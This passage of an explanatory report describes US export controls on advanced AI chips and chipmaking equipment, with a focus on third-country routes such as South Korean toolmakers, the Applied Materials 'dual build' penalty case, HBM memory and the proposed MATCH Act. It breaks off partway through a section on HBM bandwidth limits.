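# Third-country routes around semiconductor export controls: South Korea, overseas subsidiaries and rented computing power

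## What the export controls restrict and where third countries come in

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. These chips are the data-center processors that companies use to train and run AI systems. Under these export controls, a seller needs a license, which the US government refuses by default for most of these goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, known as the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

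Third countries, which neither impose a control nor are its target, weaken these restrictions in four ways. Companies there sell China chipmaking technology that their own governments do not restrict. Chinese companies set up subsidiaries there and buy chips through them. Traders there ship chips onward to China. Data centers there keep the chips but rent out their computing power to Chinese customers over a network. Some of this trade breaks US law, and some was lawful until BIS changed the rules, most recently on November 19, 2026, when it began requiring a license for large-scale rentals of computing power.

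### Who makes the chips, and why the United States restricts them

Making an advanced AI chip involves companies in several countries. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design the best-known ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the processor in the same package. A processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data, which wastes money in a data center that cost billions of dollars. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the HBM market, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS. The industry analyst Dylan Patel has estimated that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

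The machines come from another small group of firms. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, Tokyo Electron is Japanese, ASML is Dutch, and South Korea has smaller makers such as SEMES. Their tools deposit thin layers of material on a silicon wafer, print patterns on it with light, etch the patterns and measure the result. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, has no access to the most advanced printing machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, but it has made AI chips for the Chinese technology company Huawei with older machines by printing each layer in several passes. This workaround is why the controls cover many lesser-known tools as well as the famous ones.

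The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives mainly military reasons for the controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argues that advanced chips and supercomputers help China develop weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance, and that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of all of these. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) adds an economic aim, which is to keep the American lead in chips and computing and to slow China's effort to build a self-sufficient industry. The two aims are hard to separate because Chinese policy applies commercial technology to military uses.

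Some critics dispute that the controls serve the second aim, arguing that they push China to develop its own technology faster. But China had already adopted the goal of a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the broad US controls, and its government restricts foreign firms' access to the market as Chinese firms catch up. The disagreement is therefore about how much the controls add to an effort that was already under way.

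### What counts as an export, and what needs a license

US jurisdiction over chips extends beyond the US border. In *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the Bureau of Industry and Security claims authority over every item in the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, and certain goods made abroad. These items are "subject to the EAR", but they need a license only if another provision requires one because of what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or how they will use it. Until November 2026, for example, a server with Nvidia chips in Kuala Lumpur could fall under US jurisdiction even though its owner needed no license to sell it to a Malaysian company in the same city.

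An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines a re-export as a shipment of an item under US jurisdiction from one foreign country to another. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. If a company in Kuala Lumpur sells its machines to the company next door, that is an in-country transfer. It is also an in-country transfer if the company keeps the machines but puts them to a different use, which becomes important once BIS starts to regulate what data centers do with their chips.

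The controls depend heavily on Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. CSIS counted 24 of them in December 2024, including China, Iran, Russia and North Korea. BIS generally treats Macau the same way for advanced chips, and it counts Hong Kong as part of China. Sending an advanced AI chip to one of these places requires a license rather than being banned outright, but applications usually face a "presumption of denial", meaning that the policy is to refuse them.

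The Entity List names organizations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and suppliers need a license to send them controlled items. Its weakness is that a company can have many names, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the list covers only the parts of a firm and the subsidiaries that BIS has named. BIS wrote a rule extending the restrictions to companies in which listed entities own half or more, but BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended that rule for a year from November 2025.

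Two further rules decide when a product made abroad falls under US control at all.

Under the foreign direct product rule, US controls apply to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it was made in a plant whose major equipment is itself a product of such technology. In 2020 the United States used this rule to stop TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed, since TSMC relied heavily on American machines. Korean HBM falls under US control for the same reason. For advanced AI chips the rule applies to any destination, so a chip shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data center is subject to the EAR even if it never passes through the United States.

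Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product normally stays outside US control if controlled US content makes up 25 percent or less of its value, or 10 percent or less for a few destinations under the heaviest sanctions. A $10 million chipmaking machine built abroad with $2 million of controlled US parts is 20 percent controlled US content by value, so this rule would not restrict its export to China, though others might. For certain advanced machines, however, BIS has set the permitted share at zero. If such a machine contains a US-origin chip and is bound for a D:5 country, it falls under US control whatever the chip is worth, unless the exporting country qualifies for an exemption.

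### How BIS measures a chip

Controls on chips need a number that separates a restricted chip from an unrestricted one. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies and adds. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and a chip can often perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Multiplying the number of operations per second by the bit length makes the two rates comparable. Each combined multiplication and addition counts as two operations, as it usually does in the speeds manufacturers advertise.

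Nvidia rates one H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The limit is 4,800, and a single H100 has more than three times that. (At 8 bits, the chip performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second, which gives the same TPP.) Under the Code of Federal Regulations, license applicants must add up the TPP of every chip in a shipment, so a thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million.

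### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

Until 2022 the United States mostly restricted particular Chinese companies, Huawei above all. On October 7, 2022, BIS extended the controls to the whole country. It required licenses for advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, certain chipmaking equipment, and many goods destined for Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The rule also limited what American citizens and companies could do to support such factories.

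Nvidia responded within weeks. The 2022 limit was based on both a chip's calculating speed and how fast it exchanges data with neighboring chips. Nvidia cut the data exchange speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second to produce the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of connection speed and relied on TPP and "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, and this put both Nvidia models over the limit.

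The October 2023 rule also set much of the controls' current geographic scope. BIS extended the license requirement for advanced chips from China and Macau to other countries it considered risky, but promised to look favorably on most applications for those outside Group D:5. It also introduced a headquarters test, under which sellers needed a license from November 17, 2023 to supply any company that was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent was, wherever the goods were going.

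The controls still did not cover HBM, so Chinese chip designers could buy large volumes of it. Huawei got most of its supply from Samsung. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which BIS announced on December 2, 2024, restricted sales to China of HBM that moves more than 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of area. According to one analysis that CSIS cites, this leaves China with HBM2, a type introduced in 2016, and BIS permits its sale only under conditions on who uses it and for what.

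The same package extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. A machine could now fall under US control if it contained a single chip made with American tools. CSIS observed that almost every chipmaking machine fits this description, including Chinese ones. The rule was meant for companies in allied countries, which have US business to lose. Nobody expected Chinese firms inside China to comply. BIS exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls of their own. The exemption covered Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea.

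In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to deal with third countries as a group. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could trade in chips freely. China, Russia and other adversaries faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries were in the middle tier, with a cap on the total computing power they could import and a path to approval for individual data centers. The rule also addressed Chinese use of cloud computing services.

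The rule never took effect in practice. Industry and several US partners protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce it, but BIS did not delete it from the regulations until November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure in the meantime which parts of the rule still applied, since some merely restated earlier guidance.

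The administration meanwhile began allowing more chip sales to China. In August 2025 it approved sales of the H20, a slower Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, in exchange for 15 percent of the proceeds. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship its H200 to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented the decision on January 15, 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so its TPP is also about 15,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-center chips do not qualify for this review.

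A license under this rule has several conditions. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and the total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test at least a sample of every shipment. The buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places. Because of the laboratory test, chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States on their way to China. The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that they would presumably be subject to a 25 percent tariff on entry.

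Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the sales in a bureau announcement as a way to "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Tang and Tran (2026) doubted this in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. They cited estimates that the rule would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that China's own factories were likely to make that year. They also saw no sign that China would, in return, slow its effort to replace American chips.

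The January rule changed very little for third countries. Case-by-case review applies to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Re-exports and sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere still face a presumption of denial. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips at its subsidiary in Singapore.

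### Four routes, four facts

An export control has to depend on a fact about the transaction that the seller can find out and the government can prove. That fact differs among the four third-country routes.

Whether the EAR applies when a South Korean firm sells an etching machine to a factory in China depends on who made the machine and with whose technology. If American companies and technology played too small a part, the EAR does not apply, and any restriction has to come from South Korean law. The danger for the US is backfilling, in which one country's suppliers take over sales that another country's controls have stopped. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary in 2024, said she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea". The US can address this through the expanded foreign direct product rule and by persuading allies to adopt their own controls.

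A rule based on the chips' origin or destination can miss purchases through subsidiaries, because the chips are American in design and the destination may raise no concern. The headquarters test is meant to cover these sales by looking at who owns the buyer. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the test had remained in force. The test is harder to apply than one based on location, because the shipping address is on the invoice but the buyer's ultimate parent may be several companies up the ownership chain. When BIS introduced the test, it asked the public whether exporters could get the information they would need.

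The legality of a re-export depends largely on where the item ends up. A trader in Southeast Asia may buy servers as a local company for declared local use, and the sale may look legitimate. The offense comes later, when the servers leave for China without a license. Delivering a controlled item to a user or country other than the one declared is called diversion. The evidence is in warehouses and customs records abroad, where BIS has few staff. According to CSIS, the agency has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports. It relies heavily on exporters to check their own customers.

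Renting computing power changes none of these facts. Suppose a Japanese company buys H100s, installs them in Osaka and rents them to a firm in Beijing. The buyer is not Chinese and the chips stay in Japan, so only a rule about who uses them can cover the arrangement. In its October 2023 rule, BIS asked for comments on customers who rent computing power to develop large AI models, and on how a provider could recognize them. It did not impose a general license requirement until three years later. In the meantime, Tang and Tran described cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies.

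### Gaps and violations

Using a gap in the export controls is legally very different from violating them, although both are often called evasion in public debate. Someone who uses a gap does something the rules do not cover and so does not violate them, even if the result is exactly what the rules were written to prevent.

Nvidia's H800 chip was one gap in the export controls. Another was Huawei's sale of its phone business, Honor, to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not add Honor to the Entity List, and Honor resumed working with American suppliers, reportedly with some of Huawei's research teams on its payroll. American equipment makers also expanded production outside the United States so that they could keep shipping machines to China while technically complying with the law. The December 2024 rule then changed that law.

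Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, violated export controls between 2015 and 2021 by selling its tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015. The company pleaded guilty in July 2025 and paid about $213 million in penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Whether a sale is legal can depend on its date. Before November 17, 2023, a supplier could generally sell H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore without a license if the subsidiary was not on the Entity List and the chips would stay in Singapore. A month later, the same sale without a license was illegal.

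Many of the rules also apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user, which under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and other Chinese firms acquired American equipment through networks of shell companies that deceived the exporters. When goods reach a forbidden user this way, someone has broken the law, but it may not be the company that sold them. BIS publishes lists of "red flags", warning signs that an exporter must resolve before shipping, partly to make it harder for exporters to claim they didn't know.

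It is disputed when renting computing power to Chinese companies uses a gap in the controls and when it violates them. The Congressional Research Service wrote in September 2025 that computing from third parties was among the parts of the supply chain still open to China. In the rule of November 2026, BIS made several assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that had served Chinese companies remotely, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable".

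## South Korea as a source of chipmaking equipment

### How backfilling works

Backfilling occurs when the United States stops an American company from selling a machine to a Chinese chip factory, and the factory buys a substitute from a company in a third country. The substitute must be good enough, and the third country's government must allow the sale. The American company then loses a customer, with little harm to China.

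The switch takes time. Making a chip involves hundreds of steps, and a small error in one can ruin the wafer, so a factory tests a new machine for months before relying on it in production. The factory also needs engineers to install the machine, and a supply of spare parts for as long as the machine runs. A slower or less precise substitute still has some value to a factory that can't get anything better, but it will yield fewer working chips per wafer.

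China's own toolmakers could not fill the gap when the broad US controls began. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* put their share of the equipment that factories in China bought in 2023 at 9.6 percent, while the research firm Bernstein estimated 15 percent. Almost all of this domestic equipment was for older types of chips. The rest of what the factories bought came from abroad. After the October 2022 controls, a US official told Reuters that they would become less effective over time if other countries did not join.

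### The agreement of 2023

The United States turned first to the Netherlands and Japan. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) reports that three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, supplied about 40 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment, and that ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan supplied another 30 percent. If the Dutch and Japanese governments held their companies to similar rules, China would lose its best alternatives to American equipment.

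Japan and the Netherlands both announced controls in March 2023. Japan's covered 23 types of equipment and took effect in July, and the Dutch ones followed in September. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* explains that neither country needed a new law. Japan relied on a 1949 foreign trade act, and the Netherlands on a European Union provision that lets member states control unlisted goods on public security grounds.

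The agreement was weaker than the American rules. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help advanced Chinese factories with work that Americans could not do. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan had an equivalent of the Entity List for Chinese chip companies or specifically restricted supplies to Chinese firms that build chipmaking machines. Japan also declined to adopt a presumption of denial.

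Chinese buyers stocked up in the months before the controls took effect. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, compared with $2.9 billion in the same two months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan.

South Korea was not part of the agreement, probably because it had less to contribute. No Korean company makes the machines that print circuit patterns, which were the main American concern, and none is among the six largest equipment makers. South Korea is also a big customer of the three countries that made the deal, which supplied about 89 percent of its chipmaking equipment imports in 2018, according to customs data that Makioka and Zhang compiled. But once the leading suppliers face restrictions, a second-rank supplier becomes more valuable to China.

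### What South Korean companies make

South Korean toolmakers developed mainly as suppliers to Samsung and SK Hynix. As a result, they are strongest in some of the steps that memory factories repeat many times, and nearly absent from others.

| Equipment | South Korean suppliers | What they cannot replace |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography, which prints patterns on the wafer with light | None for the printing machines; SEMES makes machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating | ASML's machines, and the older types that Nikon and Canon make |
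| Etching, which removes material | SEMES, APTC | The hardest etching steps, such as the deep, narrow holes in storage memory, where Lam and Tokyo Electron lead |
| Deposition, which adds thin layers | Wonik IPS, Jusung Engineering, Eugene Technology | Several processes in which Applied Materials leads, including many metal layers |
| Cleaning | SEMES, Zeus, KC Tech | Some advanced Japanese machines, though Chinese firms also compete here |
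| Ion implantation, which fires charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties | No major supplier | Machines from Applied Materials and Axcelis, both American, and from smaller Japanese makers |
| Bonding, which joins chips together | Hanmi Semiconductor, Hanwha Semitech, SEMES | The most advanced "hybrid" bonders, where the Dutch company Besi leads |
| Spare parts | TCK, Hana Materials, Wonik QnC | Optics, control software and many specialized electronic parts |

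Korean companies have the clearest opportunity to backfill for American suppliers in deposition equipment. Wonik IPS and Jusung sell machines for atomic layer deposition, which builds a film roughly one layer of atoms at a time, and Jusung has relied heavily on Chinese customers. A Chinese memory factory that cannot buy an American deposition machine may find a Korean one that does the same job, because Korean memory factories use similar processes.

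Bonding equipment has become more sensitive since AI raised demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Thermo-compression bonders join the chips with heat and pressure, and South Korea's Hanmi is the leading maker of these machines for HBM. China needs them to make its own HBM, and American companies do not dominate the market, so the United States cannot treat South Korea as a secondary supplier of this equipment.

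Spare parts get less attention. The silicon, quartz and ceramic parts inside an etching machine wear out and need regular replacement. Korean companies make parts that fit American and Japanese machines, so they could help a Chinese factory keep running equipment it bought before the controls. These companies could not easily replace the software or the power supplies that create the plasma.

South Korea also has many used chipmaking machines. Samsung and SK Hynix traditionally sold old equipment to dealers, and some of it ended up in China. In March 2024 the Financial Times reported that both companies had begun storing their old machines instead because they feared an American backlash. A used Applied Materials machine remains subject to the EAR.

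### How trade changed after Japan's controls of 2019

Trade figures do not clearly show how much equipment Korean toolmakers sell to Chinese companies. Customs statistics count machines by where they come from and where they go, so they include machines that foreign companies build in South Korea, used machines, and equipment that Samsung and SK Hynix send to their own factories in China.

An earlier dispute shows how trade reroutes around an export control and how easily the trade figures can be misread. In July 2019 Japan tightened its export controls on South Korea. Japanese exporters of three chipmaking chemicals had been able to use a bulk license, but now had to apply for a license for each contract. The chemicals were hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography; and fluorinated polyimide. Japan said South Korea had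 failed to prevent the resale of strategic goods. The controls were also reportedly linked to a dispute over wartime labor.

Makioka and Zhang, economists at the Japanese research institute RIETI, used monthly customs data from January 2017 to May 2021 to estimate the effects. They compared the change in Japan's exports of each chemical to South Korea after July 2019 with the changes in its exports of the same chemical to other countries and in its exports of other goods. This "difference-in-differences" method removes changes that affected all of Japan's trade with South Korea, or all trade in that chemical. It assumes that Korean purchases would otherwise have followed the same trend as the comparison group.

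The method produces a coefficient β, which represents the change in the logarithm of exports. The percentage change is

100 × (e^β − 1).

The value of hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell by an estimated 87.9 percent (β = −2.111). The economists found no such fall for the other two chemicals. Among photoresists, Japan had restricted only those for extreme ultraviolet lithography, and in December 2019 it began allowing three-year bulk licenses for some photoresist sales.

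South Korea replaced part of its lost Japanese supply of hydrogen fluoride by importing more from the United States and Taiwan. Imports from the United States rose by an estimated 281.5 percent and those from Taiwan by an estimated 144.2 percent, but in 2018 South Korea had bought only about $0.6 million from the United States and $9 million from Taiwan, compared with $73 million from Japan. If the estimated percentages are applied to the 2018 values, South Korea lost about $64 million of Japanese supply and gained about $15 million from the other two countries.

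South Korean production probably filled much of the gap. The government promised 7.8 trillion won over seven years to develop domestic supplies of strategic materials and equipment, and by September 2020 Samsung had begun using Korean-made hydrogen fluoride. Japanese companies also expanded production at their Korean subsidiaries. Samsung bought the extra Belgian photoresist from a joint venture between the Japanese company JSR and a Belgian research institute. CSIS points to this kind of relocation as a weakness of Japan's controls. Japan had no foreign direct product rule to extend its controls to its companies' technology abroad.

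The study's most striking figure for South Korean equipment is a 506.2 percent increase in exports to China after July 2019. The estimates for each period, which use 2017 as the baseline, give a more complicated picture:

| Period | Coefficient | Exports to China relative to 2017, after allowing for other trade |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.563 | 1.8 times |
| First half of 2019 | 0.989 | 2.7 times |
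| Second half of 2019 | 2.176 | 8.8 times |
| 2020 | 2.056 | 7.8 times |
| January to May 2021 | 2.697 | 14.8 times |

Exports were already growing quickly before Japan acted, then roughly tripled between the first and second halves of 2019. Makioka and Zhang suggest that Samsung and SK Hynix moved some production to China to secure their chemical supplies, and needed machines there. Their check against a weighted combination of similar products also showed a jump. But Samsung had started building a second factory in Xi'an in 2018, which would have raised equipment shipments whatever Japan did.

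In either case, much of the equipment probably went to Korean-owned factories, and supplying those factories is not backfilling. The data also end more than a year before the US controls of October 2022. They show how fast South Korea's equipment exports can grow, but not that Korean toolmakers took sales from American ones.

### When a Korean machine falls under US control

Many Korean machines contain American valves, sensors or power supplies, which can count toward the 25 percent limit in the ordinary de minimis rule. Manufacturers rarely publish the American share of a machine's value, so outsiders cannot tell how many Korean machines exceed the limit.

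The December 2024 rule made the percentage much less important for advanced machines. One part covers specified advanced equipment bound for any D:5 country or Macau. Another covers a wider range of equipment bound for certain Chinese companies on the Entity List. Under either part, a single chip made with American tools can bring a machine under US control.

Under the new US rule, a Korean company needs a license from BIS to ship a covered deposition machine to China, as would a company in Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. A Japanese company can ship a covered deposition machine from Japan without a BIS license, even if its control unit contains the same chip, because the rule exempts shipments from Japan and the Netherlands. It may still need a Japanese license.

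South Korea could win an exemption by adopting controls much like the American ones. Its government would then decide on its own companies' license applications. The South Korean trade ministry played down the effect of the December 2024 rule, saying that it covered advanced machines that only a few Korean companies made. The rule largely left out older types of equipment for ordinary Chinese factories, and Korean companies could still lawfully sell this equipment if its American content was low enough.

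### Applied Materials and the Korean assembly line

In February 2026, Applied Materials and its South Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million for sending ion implanters to China's SMIC through South Korea without licenses. BIS (2026) described the penalty as the second-highest in its history. The case concerned the boundary between American and Korean products, and the shipments predated the rule of December 2024.

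Applied had built the core of these machines in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped it directly to SMIC. In spring 2020 the company began planning to move part of the work to South Korea because of possible US restrictions, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*. On September 25, 2020, BIS told Applied it needed a license to send SMIC this type of equipment. The next day a manager told employees they needed to "go into hyper drive" on South Korea. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December, and Applied made its first shipment through the new process in March 2021.

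Applied called the process "dual build". When SMIC placed an order, workers in Gloucester partly built the machine's modules and sent them to South Korea, typically with all the parts needed to finish them. Workers there completed the assembly, tested the modules and shipped them to China. Some modules were only stored in South Korea. Applied used the process only for SMIC and continued to supply its other customers from Gloucester.

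Applied's trade compliance staff thought the work in South Korea made the machines foreign products. They relied on "substantial transformation", the idea that a product's country of origin can change if manufacturing changes the product enough, and gave particular weight to the hours of labor in South Korea. If the machines had been foreign-made, the de minimis rule might have exempted them from US export controls.

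BIS rejected this reasoning. Substantial transformation is a customs law concept that does not appear in the EAR. Production had begun in the United States, and nearly all the parts had come from there, so the machines were still American when they left South Korea. The de minimis rule therefore did not apply.

BIS counted 54 unlicensed re-exports and two attempts between November 2020 and July 2022, with a total value of $126,250,150. The penalty was twice that amount, the legal maximum when BIS bases a civil fine on the value of the goods. Applied admitted the conduct and agreed to two audits. BIS also imposed a three-year export ban but suspended it on condition that the company paid the penalty and completed the audits.

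Applied's internal messages are unusually direct evidence of the pressure that backfilling creates. In January 2021 a manager warned that SMIC had "several of our competitors knocking on their door", offering immediate delivery. Applied expected to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in ion implanter sales, and more than $1 billion a year if it lost all its business with SMIC. It also believed that foreign competitors could quickly produce most of what it sold to SMIC. The order does not name these competitors, but South Korea has no major maker of ion implanters, so those competing for implanter sales were most likely Japanese.

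The decision did not settle how much work must be done abroad for a machine to count as foreign-made. BIS emphasized that few, if any, of the parts sent to South Korea came from outside the United States. It accepted that the outer enclosure and wafer-loading unit, which were made in Asia and shipped to SMIC from Singapore, were not subject to the EAR. An American company that builds a machine abroad mainly from foreign parts would have a stronger case than Applied did, although the December 2024 rule may now cover the machine anyway.

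### South Korea's own controls

South Korea could restrict its toolmakers itself under its Foreign Trade Act, which lets the government require export licenses for "strategic items" and for some unlisted goods that could contribute to weapons. The list of strategic items mostly follows international agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Because Wassenaar decides by consensus and includes Russia, adding new chipmaking equipment to its control list is slow and sometimes impossible.

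South Korea can restrict exports of chipmaking equipment without waiting for the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree. CSIS concludes that US allies can generally control this equipment outside the international agreements, and that a lack of legal powers does not fully explain why they have not matched the American rules. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, South Korea restricted exports of hundreds of types of goods to Russia and Belarus. It has also used a law on industrial technology to stop companies from transferring know-how to China, though that law is partly meant to protect Korean firms from competition.

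South Korea's export control powers are still narrower than those of the United States. It can restrict sales to particular users, but it has no close equivalent of the Entity List for Chinese chip companies. It also lacks a foreign direct product rule, so a Korean company could move some production abroad, as Japanese chemical makers did after 2019.

In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that the United States had asked South Korea to restrict exports to China of equipment and technology for making advanced logic and memory chips. The request broadly matched the American controls of 2022. American officials hoped for an agreement before the G7 summit that June, but South Korea did not announce one.

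The South Korean government had several reasons to be cautious. China is South Korea's largest trading partner, and Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories there. When South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defense system, China retaliated by restricting group tourism and putting pressure on Korean businesses. Losing Chinese customers could also hurt the smaller Korean toolmakers much more than it would hurt Applied Materials or Tokyo Electron, which sell to every major chipmaker in the world.

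Korean toolmakers want to sell to Chinese memory manufacturers such as CXMT and YMTC, while Samsung and SK Hynix compete with those manufacturers. *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026) reports the view that tighter equipment controls could help the Korean memory makers keep their lead, even though they might burden those companies' factories in China.

By November 2026, the pressure on Seoul was coming from the US Congress. Nam (2026), in *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map*, still described Korean restrictions on equipment exports as a possible result of proposed US legislation.

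### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It would give allies a deadline to match US controls on chipmaking equipment, and extend US controls to the exports of any that missed it. Its main targets are ASML and the Japanese lithography companies Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, but it would apply to any ally that makes the equipment it covers.

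The U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the version that went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April, would require US agencies to identify "key chokepoint" equipment and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips within 90 days of enactment. An important consideration would be whether China or another adversary can produce comparable equipment in high volume. The agencies would also have to consider parts such as lasers, optics and certain power generators.

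Allies would have to adopt two sets of controls, or others with the same practical effect. One would cover exports of chokepoint equipment to all of China. The other would cover exports of almost any relevant item to the listed factories, with a presumption of denial, and would require a license to service equipment there. The servicing requirement matters because it would affect machines that Chinese factories already own.

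After 240 days, the agencies would have to certify that all the supplier countries had complied or name those that had not. The commerce secretary could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days. The United States would then impose its own controls on exports from the countries that had not complied. Any American content would bring goods going to the listed factories under US control, and a single chip made with American technology could do the same for a machine. BIS would write to the heads of the foreign companies to explain their obligations and the penalties.

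This would change more for Japan and the Netherlands than for South Korea. They could lose the exemption they received in December 2024, which South Korea never had. South Korea could benefit, since the United States could lift its controls on exports from a country that adopted matching ones. If the United States later concluded that the country had weakened its controls, it would have to restore its own within 60 days.

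ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that the act would make it almost impossible for a future administration to change American policy, because the controls would be in a statute rather than in BIS regulations. But the April version of the act would have expired after five years.

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported Dutch objections to the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, 2026, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua based on Politico's coverage. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that European controls were already effective.

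Congressional negotiators nevertheless put the MATCH Act into the annual defense bill, whose text the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on December 8. The House could vote on the bill as early as that week. According to *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* (권, 2026), the text exempts existing factories in China if their owners' headquarters and ultimate parent are outside China and other countries of concern. The Samsung and SK Hynix plants would therefore avoid the additional controls but still need the American approvals they already require.

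The bill still covers South Korea's toolmakers despite the exemption. 권 reports that the restricted equipment includes thermo-compression and hybrid bonders as well as ASML's immersion lithography machines. The bill therefore covers Hanmi's most important product. If it becomes law in this form, Hanmi could still supply the exempt Korean-owned factories, but the South Korean government would have to restrict Hanmi's sales to Chinese HBM makers or leave the United States to do so.

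## Korean memory chips, factories in China and engineers

China gets Korean chip technology from memory makers and their former engineers, as well as from toolmakers. Samsung and SK Hynix have sold Chinese companies the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that AI chips need, and most of these sales were lawful until the end of 2024. Both companies also run large factories in China, which receive American equipment with US permission. Some of their former engineers have taken Korean manufacturing methods to Chinese competitors, and Korean courts have sent some of them to prison.

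### Why AI chips need HBM

An HBM stack often contains eight or twelve memory chips, with thousands of electrical connections running vertically through them. These connections and the short distance to the processor let the stack move far more data per second than a computer's ordinary working memory, known as DRAM.

Language models depend heavily on this speed. To produce each token, which is a word or part of a word, a chip has to read nearly all of the numbers the model learned in training. A model with 70 billion of these numbers, stored in one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads its memory at about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can read the whole model about

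3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48

times a second. Without special shortcuts, it can't produce more than about 48 tokens per second for a single user, however fast it calculates. It can serve several users with each reading, but it then needs more memory to keep track of their conversations.

SK Hynix had 50 percent of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The report lists no Chinese HBM supplier, although China's CXMT had 10 percent of the much larger DRAM market.

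### The HBM control

The rule of December 2024 limits HBM by its speed per unit of area, or memory bandwidth density. A stack of HBM2E, the type that Huawei's AI chips have used, moves up to 460 gigabytes per second and covers about 110 square millimeters:

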